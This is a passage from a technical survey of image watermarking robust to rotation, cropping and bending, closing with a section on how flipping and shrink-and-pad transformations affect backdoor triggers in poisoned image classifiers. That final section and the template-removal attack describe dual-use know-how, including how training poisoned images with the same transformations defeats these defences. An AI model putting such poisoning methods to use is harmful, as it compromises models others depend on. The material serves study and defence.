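The embedder can make most of the search unnecessary by adding a second pattern, called a template, that carries no message. The detector has the template's original form, so it can measure how the template has changed, reverse the change and then read the message. The message can't serve this purpose because its content is unknown until the detector reads it.

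O'Ruanaidh and Pereira expected the template to be more durable than the message because specifying an angle and a scale to an accuracy of 0.1% takes fewer than 20 bits, while a typical message takes about 100. In *Robust Template Matching for Affine Resistant Image Watermarks*, Pereira and Pun added a template to the image's Fourier transform to handle affine transformations. These combine shifting, rotation, scaling and shearing (slanting the picture), and six numbers describe each one.

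Lin and colleagues objected to templates because the extra pattern lowers image quality and because all images marked by the same system share it, so someone with many marked images might work out the pattern and remove it. O'Ruanaidh and Pereira had argued that interference strong enough to disable a template would ruin the image first.

*The Watermark Template Attack* (Herrigel, Voloshynovskiy and Rytsar, 2001) showed that the template a detector uses to undo rotations can be damaged without the secret key and with little loss of image quality. The template's points must stand out for the detector to find them, and the attack found them too. It succeeded in every test case, against both academic and commercial systems. The message was usually still in the image, but the detector could no longer correct for a rotation.

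A watermark can also act as its own reference if the embedder repeats it at several offsets. The marked image then partly matches shifted copies of itself, and the spacing of the matches shows how the image has changed. This avoids a separate template, but detection can still fail at either measuring the distortion or reading the mark.

Neural networks have greatly improved the measurement. *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (Fernandez, Souček and colleagues, 2025) describes SyncSeal, a system in which one network adds a faint pattern to an image and another predicts where the four corners of the received image lay in the original. Each corner has two coordinates, so four corners give the eight values needed to describe any change of perspective. The paper combines SyncSeal with existing watermarks, including TrustMark, a neural watermark from 2023. The table gives the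 share of TrustMark's bits that the decoder read correctly; guessing would give 50%.

| Distortion | TrustMark alone | TrustMark with SyncSeal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 50% | 99% |
| Crop | 53% | 92% |
| Change of perspective | 51% | 97% |

TrustMark's decoder did no better than chance on the rotated image, but it recovered almost the whole message after SyncSeal rotated the image back. This is good evidence that the rotation had not removed the signal.

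SyncSeal's predicted corners were off by 7.3 pixels on average over all the distortions tested. An error of that size would make a random pattern that changes at every pixel undetectable, so TrustMark's decoder evidently tolerates some misalignment. MBRS, an older neural watermark, gained much less from SyncSeal, and its decoder still read only 57% of the bits after the same crop. Fernandez and colleagues attribute MBRS's weakness to unsuitable training.

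*Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) combines both kinds of protection for generators that build pictures from a sequence of tokens, each corresponding loosely to a small patch. In one example, the probability that an unmarked image would match the watermark as well as the marked image did was $5 \times 10^{-38}$. Mirroring the picture raised that probability to 0.66, which is no evidence of a watermark. An added synchronisation pattern let the detector reverse the flip, and training on slightly distorted images made the watermark less sensitive to small errors in the correction.

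Templates can still interfere with the message. *What Breaks Local Watermarks* (2026) found that SyncSeal helped mainly with distortions of the whole image, such as rotation and shearing, which it was designed to handle. Adding SyncSeal to the PixelSeal watermark made the message harder to recover in several cases, possibly because PixelSeal's decoder was not trained on images containing the extra pattern.

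Some newer watermarks include the reference from the start. *AnchorMark* (2026) builds a rotation reference into images as a diffusion model generates them. In its tests, the detector still recovered the message after rotations of up to 45 degrees combined with resizing, JPEG compression, noise or blurring. This partly addresses the complaint that led to StirMark, but the tests combined rotation with only one other distortion at a time.

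### Quantities that stay the same

Instead of measuring the distortion, an embedder can put the mark in some property of the image that the distortion doesn't change. The Fourier transform provides one. It describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). If $F(k_1,k_2)$ is the transform of an image $f(x_1,x_2)$, then moving the image by $a$ pixels across and $b$ pixels down gives

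$$f(x_1-a,\,x_2-b) \;\leftrightarrow\; F(k_1,k_2)\,e^{-i(ak_1+bk_2)}$$

A shift multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a complex exponential of magnitude 1, so it changes only the phases. A sine wave shifted by a quarter of its period has zero correlation with the original but the same Fourier magnitude.

Rotating an image rotates its Fourier magnitudes by the same angle, and enlarging the image squeezes them towards the centre. To deal with both, one can describe each point in the Fourier plane by its angle $\theta$ and the logarithm of its distance from the centre, $\mu$:

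$$x = e^{\mu}\cos\theta, \qquad y = e^{\mu}\sin\theta$$

In these log-polar coordinates, rotation adds a constant to every $\theta$, and scaling adds a constant to every $\mu$. Both are now shifts, so taking the magnitude of another Fourier transform removes them. In theory, the combined procedure, called the Fourier–Mellin transform, gives the same result however someone shifts, rotates or rescales the image.

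O'Ruanaidh and Pereira found the fully invariant scheme more interesting in theory than useful in practice. One difficulty is that points on its log-polar grid fall between points on the ordinary grid. Each log-polar value is therefore an average of up to four ordinary values, and software can't accurately reverse the averaging after adding a mark. They instead kept the mark in the Fourier magnitudes, which don't change when the image shifts, and used a template to handle rotation and scaling.

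Lin and colleagues' method adds up the logarithms of the Fourier magnitudes along each of 90 directions, reducing the image to 90 numbers. Shifting the image doesn't change these numbers, and scaling changes them in a way that doesn't affect the detector's correlation measure. Rotating the image by one degree moves every number along by one place, so the detector only has to compare 90 positions. Because the averaging is inaccurate, they embedded the mark three or four times, getting closer to the intended values each time.

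Even such a short search raised the scores. When Lin and colleagues tested 10 watermarks on 10,000 unmarked images, the individual correlations centred on zero, but the highest of the 90 was usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so the threshold has to be well above that range.

The main drawback of invariance is that it leaves little room for a message. This method reduces an image to 90 numbers, which discards nearly all the places where a message could go, and its detector reported only whether a given watermark was present. Similarly, the more recent schemes with the strongest reported resistance to geometric distortion carry no message, according to *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*.

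Image normalisation is a related approach that brings every version of a picture into the same standard position. It relies on moments, which are sums over all pixels of the form

$$m_{pq} = \sum_x \sum_y x^p y^q f(x,y)$$

Dividing $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ by the total brightness $m_{00}$ gives the coordinates of the picture's centre of brightness. Higher moments describe how the brightness is spread around that centre. Software can normalise the picture by moving, turning and stretching it until these quantities reach fixed values. In *Digital Watermarking Robust to Geometric Distortions*, Dong, Brankov and colleagues (2005) embedded and read a mark relative to the normalised image. If somebody rotates the picture between embedding and reading, normalisation should return it to the same orientation.

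### Cropping and bending

Cropping undermines normalisation because moments depend on the whole picture. If a picture is 512 pixels wide and equally bright everywhere, cutting off the left tenth moves its centre of brightness about 26 pixels to the right relative to what remains. Normalisation then places the remaining 90% of the mark, though intact, about 26 pixels from the position the detector checks.

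Fourier magnitudes have a similar problem. A shift leaves them exactly the same only if pixels that leave one side of the picture re-enter on the other, and a crop deletes those pixels instead. The straight borders of a photograph also produce a strong cross in its Fourier transform. After the photograph is rotated and cropped back to an upright rectangle, this cross stays where it was even though the content has turned.

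Lin and colleagues separated the effect of shifting or enlarging a picture from the effect of cutting off part of its mark. When they surrounded each picture with unmarked grey padding, shifting it removed none of the mark and had a negligible effect on detection. Without the padding, the same shifts cut off part of the mark and made detection clearly worse. Enlarging pictures by 5% to 20% had a small effect with padding, but a severe one when the enlarged picture lost its edges.

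Claims of resistance to cropping therefore need checking. In *Estimation of geometric transformation matrices using grid-shaped pilot signals*, Kawano and Kawamura (2026) note that many methods described as robust to cropping had been tested only against clipping, which blacks out part of the picture but leaves the rest in place. Clipping is an easier test because it removes some of the signal without affecting synchronisation. Fernandez and colleagues found that MBRS was also trained with clipping instead of cropping, which probably explains its poor result after a real crop.

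StirMark's bending is also difficult to correct because it moves each part of the picture differently, whereas six numbers describe an affine transformation and eight describe a change of perspective. A template that measures one transformation for the whole image can correct only the average movement. Any remaining errors of a few pixels are enough to destroy the correlation of a fine random pattern.

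Dugelay and Petitcolas describe a possible solution, which is to divide the picture into small blocks and search for the best alignment of each. Within a block of 10 by 10 pixels, even a complicated bend is close to a simple affine transformation. But the detector then has to try far more alignments, which makes chance matches more likely.

Letting a detector align each part of an image separately makes marked and unmarked images harder to tell apart. Suppose the 10,000-pixel pattern is a tenth as strong as the random noise around it. With perfect alignment, a marked image scores 1,000 on average and an unmarked one scores 0, with a standard deviation of 100, so the two are 10 standard deviations apart. If the detector instead divides the image into 100 blocks, tries nine positions for each and keeps the best, an unmarked image would score about 1,500 and a marked one about 1,700, less than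 four standard deviations apart. Allowing for rotation and scaling within each block would reduce the gap further.

### Measuring the distortion with a grid

*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, from September 2026, still lists geometric robustness among the field's least well solved problems. Kawano and Kawamura's work, published in January 2026, gives a good idea of what is and isn't possible now.

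Kawano and Kawamura's template is a grid of faint lines, five pixels wide and 100 pixels apart in large photographs. They put the lines in one of the colour channels and the message in the brightness channel, so the two interfere less. They embedded the lines with quantisation index modulation, Chen and Wornell's rounding method, using three sets of permitted values instead of two. Vertical and horizontal lines use different pairs of these values, so the detector can tell them apart after a rotation.

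The detector reads a value from each pixel and adds up the values along straight lines at every angle, an operation called the Radon transform. Values along a grid line reinforce each other, so the sums have sharp peaks at two angles. The distance between peaks at each angle gives the spacing of the lines. The detector uses the two angles and two spacings to calculate the combined rotation, scaling and shearing, and then reverses it.

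A grid works well against cropping because it repeats, so any large enough piece contains several lines. But it doesn't show which part of the picture remains, since moving the grid by exactly 100 pixels leaves it looking the same. Kawano and Kawamura solved this by placing the message around distinctive points in the image, which the detector can find again after a crop.

The tests used six photographs of 4,608 by 3,456 pixels, each cropped to 1,080 by 1,080 after the distortion. The estimates were almost exact for rotations from 0 to 90 degrees and for shearing below 70 degrees. When a 300-bit message was also embedded, the median share of wrong bits stayed below 10% for every rotation. That could still mean nearly 30 wrong bits, so a practical system would need to use part of its payload for error correction.

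The detector did much worse on small pictures. One test cropped ten photographs of 768 by 512 pixels, with grid lines 50 pixels apart, to 256 by 256 pixels. This left about five lines in each direction, compared with 10 or 11 in the large crops. The estimates were correct for only about half of these images. With one combination of scaling and two shears, the detector produced no estimate for seven of the ten.

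The grid also looks the same upside down, which leaves two possible rotations 180 degrees apart. In the experiments, Kawano and Kawamura tried both and kept the one that gave fewer errors in the message. They acknowledge that a real detector, which doesn't know the message, would need additional known bits to choose.

Adding the grid lowered the average PSNR from 38.29 to 37.25 decibels. The experiments covered geometric distortions but not JPEG compression, which usually degrades colour more than brightness. The permitted values are only three levels apart, so an error of more than 1.5 levels can change what the detector reads from a pixel. Summing hundreds of pixels along each line should compensate for many such errors, but bending the image would curve the lines and weaken the sums.

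## What does it mean to tie a watermark to the structure of an image?

Kawano and Kawamura placed their message around distinctive points in the picture, and many other watermarks also rely on an image's content. Researchers call them "structural" or "content-based", but these words cover three different ideas:

- Edges and texture can hide a stronger mark, because viewers are less likely to notice changes there.
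- Corners and other distinctive points can show the detector where the mark is.
- The positions of the edges can be the carrier, so that the embedder writes the message by moving edges slightly.

A watermark can use one of these ideas without the others. For example, a mark that is stronger in textured areas can still fail after a small crop if the detector finds it by counting pixels from the image's top-left corner. A mark is structure-anchored only if its position depends on edges, corners or regions in the image's content.

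### Second-generation watermarking

In *Towards second generation watermarking schemes*, Kutter, Bhattacharjee and Ebrahimi (1999) proposed building watermarks on local features of an image, such as corners or patches of texture. They called the existing schemes, which changed pixels or frequency coefficients, the first generation, and objected that these did not put the mark in the perceptually significant parts of the image. Cox and colleagues had chosen the largest coefficients for that purpose, but each of those coefficients describes a wave across the whole picture rather than a local feature.

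One scheme finds distinctive points in the image and divides it into Voronoi regions, each containing the pixels closest to one point. The embedder adds a spread-spectrum mark to every region. The detector finds the points again, redraws the regions and reads each one separately.

Tying a watermark to an image's structure works only with suitable features. According to *Self-Synchronizing Robust Texel Watermarking in Gaussian Scale-Space* (Schlauweg, Pröfrock and colleagues, 2008), Kutter and colleagues wanted features that withstand compression, noise, rotation, shifting and scaling. After a crop, the detector should also find the remaining features in the same places. Image normalisation fails this cropping requirement, but a corner is more likely to meet it because it depends only on the pixels around it.

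The points that Kutter and colleagues used did not meet all these requirements. Schlauweg and colleagues note that the points were not inherently robust to scaling, so the detector still needed an exhaustive search.

### Marking the triangles between corners

Bas, Chassery and Macq (2002), in *Méthode de tatouage fondée sur le contenu*, developed what became a standard example of the feature-point approach. It starts with the Harris detector, which computer-vision researchers designed in the 1980s to find corners. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the rates at which brightness changes across and down the image. The detector averages their products over a small window $w$ around each pixel and combines them into a score:

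$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \langle X^2\rangle_w & \langle XY\rangle_w \\ \langle XY\rangle_w & \langle Y^2\rangle_w \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \det M - k\,(\operatorname{tr} M)^2$$

The two eigenvalues of $M$ measure how much the brightness varies in two perpendicular directions. On a straight edge, one might be 200 and the other 0. Their product, the determinant, is then 0, and with $k = 0.04$ (a common choice) the score is −1,600. At a corner, both might be 100, which gives a score of 8,400. Corners make better landmarks because they fix a position in both directions, while points along a straight edge look the same.

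The embedder then works as follows:

1. It fills a right-angled triangle, half of a 64 by 64 pixel square, with a secret random pattern of +1 and −1.
2. It finds the corners in the image, keeping only the strongest in each neighbourhood so that they don't all crowd into one textured area.
3. It joins them into triangles by Delaunay triangulation, a rule that depends only on where the points lie relative to each other. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the picture therefore doesn't change which points it joins.
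4. It stretches the random pattern to fit each triangle.
5. It makes the pattern stronger where the image has edges and fine detail, and adds it to the image.

The last step uses structure to hide the mark, while the earlier ones use it to locate the mark.

The detector finds the corners and redraws the triangles. It stretches each triangle back to the original shape, applies a filter that suppresses the picture's own content, and correlates the result with the secret pattern. It reports a watermark if the correlation for any one triangle passes the threshold or if the average over all triangles is high enough.

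A triangle's three corners have six coordinates, enough to determine an affine transformation, so the detector can correct each triangle separately. Together, these corrections can approximate even StirMark's bending, and they require much less searching than the block-by-block alignment that Dugelay and Petitcolas described.

Bas and colleagues tested the scheme on four pictures distorted with StirMark. The detector found the mark in 23 of 66 triangles in the Lena portrait and 21 of 65 in a picture of water, but in only 3 of 66 for a tree and 3 of 62 for a baboon's face.

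Detecting the watermark in three triangles is still enough to identify a marked image. Bas and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at one in 10,000. If that rate applies to each triangle separately, about one in 26 million unmarked images with 62 triangles would produce three or more detections. A single detection would be much weaker evidence, since about one in 160 such images would produce one.

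The failures in the baboon and tree images show that using structure to hide a mark can conflict with using it to locate the mark. Dense texture hides a strong mark well, but Bas and colleagues explain that it also lowers the correlation and makes the corners harder to find again.

### Finding the same triangles again

A triangle is useful only if the detector finds all three of its corners. If it finds each corner with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it finds all three only 51% of the time. In a large triangulation, losing one point typically destroys about six triangles, and the triangulation fills the gap with about four new ones that the embedder never marked. Detecting an extra point does similar damage.

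*Geometrically Invariant Watermarking Using Feature Points* (2002), the main journal paper on the triangle scheme, compared three kinds of feature point. But Lee, Kang and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluation of Feature Extraction Techniques for Robust Watermarking* (2005) that it counted individual points instead of the triangles that carry the mark. They measured the triangles, using 15 images of 512 by 512 pixels, some from satellites. The images averaged about 70 to 80 triangles each. After processing an image, they converted the new triangles back to the original coordinates and counted a triangle as found again if it differed from the original by less than two pixels.

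They compared three ways of choosing points. The first was the Harris detector. The second, which Kutter and colleagues had used, applies "Mexican hat" filters, which compare a spot with its surroundings at two fixed sizes. The third and newest looks for scale-invariant keypoints, which stand out when the software examines the picture at many levels of blur. The table gives the average share of triangles found again.

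| Processing | Harris corners | Mexican hat points | Scale-invariant keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 50 | 46% | 87% | 65% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 35% | 66% | 34% |
| Rotation by 1 degree, with cropping | 32% | 50% | 42% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees, with cropping | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Crop of 10% | 26% | 18% | 31% |
| Scaling to 80% | 19% | 0% | 10% |
| Scaling to 110%, with cropping | 27% | 5% | 20% |

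No detector did best under every distortion. The Mexican hat points survived compression well because each depends on a fairly wide area, but almost all of them failed when the image was resized, because the filters were not resized to match. The Harris corners did best under scaling, but only 47% of their triangles survived light compression at JPEG quality 90, and 46% survived at quality 40. The small difference suggests that almost any disturbance was enough to change which of several similar corners was strongest.

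Cropping unavoidably loses some triangles because it removes part of the picture. Lee and colleagues considered the overall results acceptable, since one correctly read triangle can prove ownership. If 19% survive, an image with 73 triangles would keep about 14. But their test covered only the triangles, and the mark inside each surviving triangle also has to withstand the processing. The detector must also search a little around each triangle, because it can be misaligned by up to two pixels.

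### Regions that change shape with the image

Later schemes looked for regions that each stand alone, rather than joining points into triangles. Tsai, Huang and colleagues used the Hessian-affine detector in *A Feature-Based Digital Image Watermarking for Copyright Protection and Content Authentication* (2007). The detector finds blob-like spots, chooses a size for each and fits an ellipse to the surrounding brightness pattern. It then stretches the ellipse into a circle, refines the position and repeats these steps until the shape stops changing.

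Researchers call such regions affine-covariant because they should change with the picture. If somebody stretches the image sideways, the ellipse stretches too, and turning it back into a circle should recover the same contents. A circle's outline doesn't show how far it has been rotated, so Tsai and colleagues rotated each circle until its most common brightness gradient pointed in a fixed direction. They then added a 100-bit watermark, stronger in textured areas, and turned the circles back into ellipses.

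Losing one such region doesn't disturb its neighbours, but the results were still modest. The detector recovered all 19 regions from the unaltered marked Lena image, but only five after a one-degree rotation, eight after a 10% crop, and one at half size. After StirMark's random bending, it recovered four regions in Lena and none of 25 in the baboon, although local distortion is what feature-based schemes should handle best.

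Compression did even more damage, leaving only three of the 19 regions at JPEG quality 80 and none at quality 20. The spread-spectrum mark of Cox and colleagues had survived quality 5, but its detector had access to the original image. An earlier scheme by Tang and Hang, which used Mexican hat points, kept six of its eight regions at quality 80 but none after a five-degree rotation.

Tsai and colleagues also calculated how often an unmarked image would pass by chance. A region counts as marked if at least 70 of its 100 bits match. Among unmarked images with 20 regions each, about one in 1,300 has at least one region that passes, and about one in 3.4 million has two or more. The single region found after halving the picture is therefore fairly weak evidence of a watermark, but the five found after a slight rotation are overwhelming evidence.

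### Why these marks usually carry one bit

A detector can show that a mark is present by finding some of the features, but to recover a message it must also read the bits in the right order. Schlauweg and colleagues faced this problem when they stored 32 bits in the strength of blobs, which are light or dark spots of texture. Their embedder and detector both use the strongest blob as a reference and order the others by their distance from it.

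If a blob disappears or a new one appears, every later bit shifts by one place. Deleted columns of pixels had defeated SysCoP in the same way, but here the detector causes the failure by selecting different features. A new blob can also displace a neighbour from the list, because the scheme doesn't allow the chosen blobs to overlap.

Schlauweg and colleagues strengthened the chosen blobs to make them easier to find again, and used an error-correcting code that can handle missing and extra bits. On 60 images, the code led to far fewer errors than embedding twice as many bits. It could not handle the blobs that a crop removes, so they left cropping as an open problem. An attacker could also disturb the order of all the other blobs by changing the reference blob.

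Ma, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Local Geometric Distortions Resilient Watermarking Scheme Based on Symmetry* (2020) that most feature-based watermarks still carried only one bit. They cited one exception that carried several bits and tolerated many local distortions, but it was weak against ordinary processing and distortions of the whole image. They suspected that local features are not robust enough to other kinds of change. Their own scheme uses a repeated, mirrored pattern for synchronisation instead. Kawano and Kawamura's recent method still uses feature points, but only after its grid has corrected the distortion.

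### Moving edges to write a message

The schemes described so far use features mainly to decide where a mark goes, and change brightness values there. A warping watermark instead moves the features themselves. *Digital watermarking by geometric warping* (Maes and van Overveld, 1998) introduced the idea, and a patent by Maes, Van Overveld and Rongen, *Embedding and detecting a watermark in images*, describes it in detail.

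The watermark is a secret pattern of lines, dense enough that half of the image's pixels lie near a line. In an unmarked image, about half of the salient points, such as strong edge pixels or corners, should therefore lie near a line by chance. The embedder slightly warps the image around some of the other salient points to move them closer to the lines. The detector finds the salient points again and reports a watermark if clearly more than half lie near a line.

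In the patent's example, 541 of 1,014 salient points (53%) were near the lines at first. The embedder moved another 354 near them, raising the total to 895 (88%). But when the detector recomputed the salient points from the marked image, only 708 of 1,014 (70%) were near the lines. Warping had changed which pixels counted as salient, so nearly half of the excess over 50% disappeared before any compression or resizing.

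Even so, 708 is far above the expected 507. If the points were independent, the difference would be more than 12 standard deviations. Points along the same edge are not independent, so the real margin is smaller, but chance is still unlikely to explain it.

The detector can also check a rotated or scaled version of the line pattern quickly. It needs to find the salient points only once. Maes and colleagues estimate that each check then takes time proportional to $K \log n$ for $K$ points in an image $n$ pixels wide, whereas a full correlation takes time proportional to $n^2$. For 1,014 points in an image 512 pixels wide, this means very roughly 9,000 steps instead of 262,000.

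A salient point counts only if it lies within a permitted distance of a line, so a small disturbance can change whether it counts. In a later patent application, Van Overveld, Rongen and Houwing replaced salient points with salient regions. A region can lie partly on the pattern, so small disturbances matter less.

### Why edge positions survive compression

In *Content-Based Watermarking by Geometric Warping and Feature-Based Image Segmentation* (2006), Pröfrock, Schlauweg and Müller explained why this carrier should resist compression. If brightness jumps from 50 to 200 at an object's border, moving the border by 0.3 pixels changes the brightness beside it by about 45 levels, far more than most invisible watermarks could add. Viewers may not notice the change because the border looks the same and has moved only very slightly.

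Compression software is designed to keep errors in pixel values small. Moving the border back would create a large error, so compression tends to leave the border in place, which preserves the message.

For this method to work, the embedder and the detector must identify the same parts of the image as having edges strong enough to use. An earlier scheme by Pröfrock and colleagues sorted blocks into suitable and unsuitable ones. Compression could push a borderline block into the other group, which might destroy one bit or the whole message.

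For this reason, the 2006 scheme divides the picture into 20 segments with equal total edge strength and puts one bit in each, so a segment with one strong edge can be as useful as one with many weak edges. After strong compression, the detector could still recover about 90% of each segment's area. At JPEG quality 10, it read 92.9% of the bits correctly, or one or two wrong bits per image on average.

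### The 2008 result and its limit

Two years later, Pröfrock, Schlauweg and Müller, in *Improved Geometric Warping-Based Watermarking*, removed the segments as well. A filter passes over the image and compares each small block with one cycle of a sine wave and one of a cosine wave. This gives two numbers for each block: $L$, which rises with the strength of the block's edges, and $s$, a value between 0 and 1 that depends on where those edges lie.

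For each bit, a secret key selects many places spread over the whole picture. The detector takes an average in which stronger edges count for more:

$$s^* = \frac{\sum_j L_j s_j}{\sum_j L_j}$$

The bit is 0 if the weighted average is below 0.5 and 1 if it is above. If a strong edge has $L = 9$ and $s = 0.7$, and a weak one has $L = 1$ and $s = 0.2$, the average is 0.65, so the bit is 1. Compression might move the weak edge's $s$ anywhere between 0 and 1, but the average would stay between 0.63 and 0.73. The scheme no longer has to select edges that are strong enough, since weak ones have little influence.

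The embedder writes the message by placing control points 16 pixels apart and repeatedly trying small movements of each, keeping those that bring the averages closer to the intended bits. No control point moves by more than 0.3 of a pixel, a level at which an earlier viewing study by the same group found no visible loss of quality. PSNR would be a poor guide here because it penalises the large brightness changes beside a moved edge even if nobody can see them.

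Pröfrock and colleagues tested 930 greyscale frames from five videos, with 352 by 288 pixels and 20 bits per frame. They compressed the frames with H.264, a common video standard, until the PSNR fell to 20.6 decibels. This is a typical error of about 24 brightness levels, compared with about four for the images that Telegram recompressed. The bit error rate was 0.0013, or roughly one wrong bit in every 38 frames.

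The paper's graphs show error rates as low as $10^{-15}$, but 930 frames contain only 18,600 bits. Some of the lower rates therefore need more caution, because they must be estimates from a statistical model rather than counts. A rate of 0.0013 corresponds to about 24 expected wrong bits, which is enough to measure.

The mark also withstood strong noise, with an error rate of 0.0023 when the researchers randomly warped the frames by up to one pixel, more than three times the embedding limit. Random movements partly cancel in the average, while the embedder's movements are all designed to push it in the intended direction.

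The error rates after scaling and cropping were also low, at 0.0016 after a reduction to 6.25% of the original pixels and 0.005 after the loss of 75% of the frame. But in both tests, Pröfrock and colleagues assumed that the detector knew how the frame had been scaled or cropped. In *CASIAL*'s terms, the cropping test measured region removal without desynchronisation. It shows that the message is redundant enough to survive the loss of most of the picture, but not that a detector could work out which part of the frame remains.

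This limit follows from the design. The message is stored in the positions of edges, but the key selects where to read it without regard to the image's content, so the mark is not structure-anchored. Pröfrock and colleagues chose this approach because compression can disturb a content-based selection and an attacker can exploit it. To handle unknown scaling, cropping or rotation, they suggested adding a noise-like template, which the message should tolerate because it resists noise well. The detector would then depend on finding that template.

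## What do ordinary flipping, resizing and padding do to backdoor triggers?

A watermark detector can search for a misplaced mark or measure how an image has moved. A backdoored classifier normally does neither, so a displaced trigger works only if the trained network also responds to it in its new position.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, ran the first systematic tests of how these transformations affect backdoor triggers. The 2021 paper by Li and colleagues mentioned earlier is a shorter version of that paper. The experiments used CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and two then-standard networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34.

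### Moving and dimming a patch

The first experiments used BadNets, a 2017 attack that stamps a small opaque patch onto images. Here the patch was a black and grey square, 3 by 3 pixels, in the bottom right-hand corner. Li and colleagues described a trigger by its location and its appearance. They defined location as the position of the bottom right-hand pixel of the smallest box that contains the whole pattern, and appearance as the colours and arrangement of the pixels in that box. They trained the network on one version of the trigger, then changed either its location or its appearance in the test images.

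Moving the patch by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. The patch is only 3 by 3 pixels, so a shift of two pixels both across and down leaves just one of its nine pixels inside the original square.

When Li and colleagues darkened the trigger's grey pixels, bringing them closer to the black ones, the attack's success rate fell sharply, but brightening them did not lower it. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests many attacks against many defences, found much the same for two triggers that cover the whole image. The stronger the trigger in a test image, the more likely it was to activate the backdoor. A spread-spectrum watermark behaves similarly, because its correlation score grows with the strength of the mark.

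The location result is less general than it looks because these experiments added the patch after randomly cropping the training images, so it was in exactly the same place every time. An attacker who only contributes files to somebody else's dataset can't keep the patch in one place, because the training code crops and flips the images after the patch has been added, moving it with the rest of the picture.

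### Transforming the test image as a defence

If a small shift disables the trigger, a defender can shift every image before classifying it. This takes almost no time and requires no retraining, clean data or knowledge of the trigger. Li and colleagues tried Flip, which mirrors the image left to right, and ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position inside a black frame of the original size. For example, a 32 by 32 image shrunk to 28 by 28 can sit in 25 positions in the frame.

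The table gives the attack success rates of three methods on VGG-19. BadNets now uses a black and white patch, the blended attack adds the same patch faintly, and Consistent Attack is a clean-label attack whose trigger is symmetric from left to right.

| Attack | No defence | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels and pad | Shrink by 4 pixels and pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
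| Blended | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Consistent Attack | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |

Flipping lowered the BadNets model's clean accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.0%, while shrinking images by four pixels lowered it to 87.6%. ResNet-34 did slightly better. Its clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4%, and the attack success rate fell to 1.5%.

A success rate of 1.6% is close to what would be expected without a backdoor. VGG-19 misclassified 12.4% of clean images after shrinking. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 1.4% of the images.

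Misplacement is probably only part of the explanation. If all 25 positions are equally likely, padding returns the patch to its corner 4% of the time, but the success rate was lower than 4%. Shrinking also changes the patch's appearance, leaving it about 2.6 pixels wide, with its colours mixed with those around it by resampling. Shrinking by only two pixels leaves nine possible positions, so the patch returns to its corner 11% of the time. The 22.7% success rate suggests that this less damaged patch still worked in its corner, and sometimes close by.

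Changing pixel values without moving them did far less. On ResNet-34, Li and colleagues added random noise until clean accuracy fell to 36.4%, yet BadNets still succeeded every time. All three attacks kept success rates of at least 92% under random changes to hue, contrast, brightness and saturation. O'Ruanaidh and Pereira's watermark had shown the same contrast, surviving StirMark when the geometric distortions were turned off. The backdoor triggers were fairly easy to see, however, and the compression experiments described earlier show that fainter ones can disappear even when they aren't moved.

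Flipping failed against Consistent Attack because the trigger is its own mirror image. Let $M$ be the operation that mirrors an image. If the trigger pattern $t$ and its strengths $\alpha$ are both symmetric, then

$$M\big((1-\alpha)\otimes x + \alpha\otimes t\big) = (1-\alpha)\otimes M(x) + \alpha\otimes t$$

Flipping an image that contains a symmetric trigger mirrors the photograph but leaves the trigger unchanged and in its original place. The mirrored photograph still shows the same object. A watermark stored in Fourier magnitudes survives shifts for a similar reason, because shifting an image doesn't change those magnitudes. Such invariance covers only particular operations, and shrinking the image by four pixels reduced the same symmetric trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

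### Training on transformed triggers

A trigger without any symmetry can also survive, if the network has learned to respond to its transformed versions. Li and colleagues defined a trigger's robustness to a transformation $T$ as its success rate after that transformation:

$$R_T(S) = \Pr\big[\,C(T(S(x))) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\,\big]$$

Here $S$ adds the trigger to an image $x$ with true label $y$, and $C$ is the classifier. The tests were then repeated with poisoned images that were randomly flipped, and shrunk and padded by up to four pixels, during training.

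Flipping and shrinking stopped working as defences. On VGG-19, BadNets succeeded 100% of the time after flipping and after shrinking by two or four pixels. The blended attack succeeded at least 98.7% of the time, and Consistent Attack reached 90.9% after shrinking by four pixels, compared with 3.7% before.

Li and colleagues transformed the clean training images as well as the poisoned ones when they evaluated the attacks against the defences, to rule out a trivial explanation for this result. If only the poisoned images had black borders, the network might have learned to associate a black border with the attacker's label, and ShrinkPad would then have supplied a trigger by adding that border.

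They also looked at which pixels most influenced the output. In the ordinary backdoored network, shrinking and padding a triggered image moved the influence from the patch to the outline of the object. In the network trained on transformed triggers, it stayed on the patch. This is consistent with the network having learned to respond to the patch in many positions and sizes. The network has no step that measures the shift and reverses it, whereas SyncSeal does this for watermarks.

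When triggers were trained with shrinking of up to four pixels, shrinking the image by more than that made the defence work again. Consistent Attack became less successful as the transformations in training became more varied, which Li and colleagues attributed to the attack's small number of poisoned images. A defender can therefore try stronger transformations than those used in training, but these also make clean images harder to recognise. *REFINE* (2025), which proposes a different defence, tested ShrinkPad against BadNets and found that wider padding lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy.

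### Who applies the transformations

Only an attacker who controls training can choose the transformations directly, but one who just supplies images may still vary the trigger among them. The person training the model may also accidentally help the trigger survive transformations by using ordinary augmentation. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 experiments as a warning that training with augmentation can make a backdoored network insensitive to the same operations later.

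Ordinary augmentation can also hurt the attacker by damaging or removing the trigger. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds four pixels of padding on every side and then cuts out a random 32 by 32 square, which has 81 possible positions. A 3 by 3 patch in the corner of the original image survives whole in only 25 of them (31%) and disappears completely in 32. *BackdoorBench* found that, for most attacks, the network's errors on poisoned training images fell below its errors on clean ones. BadNets was an exception, and the paper offers this kind of damage to the trigger as a possible reason.

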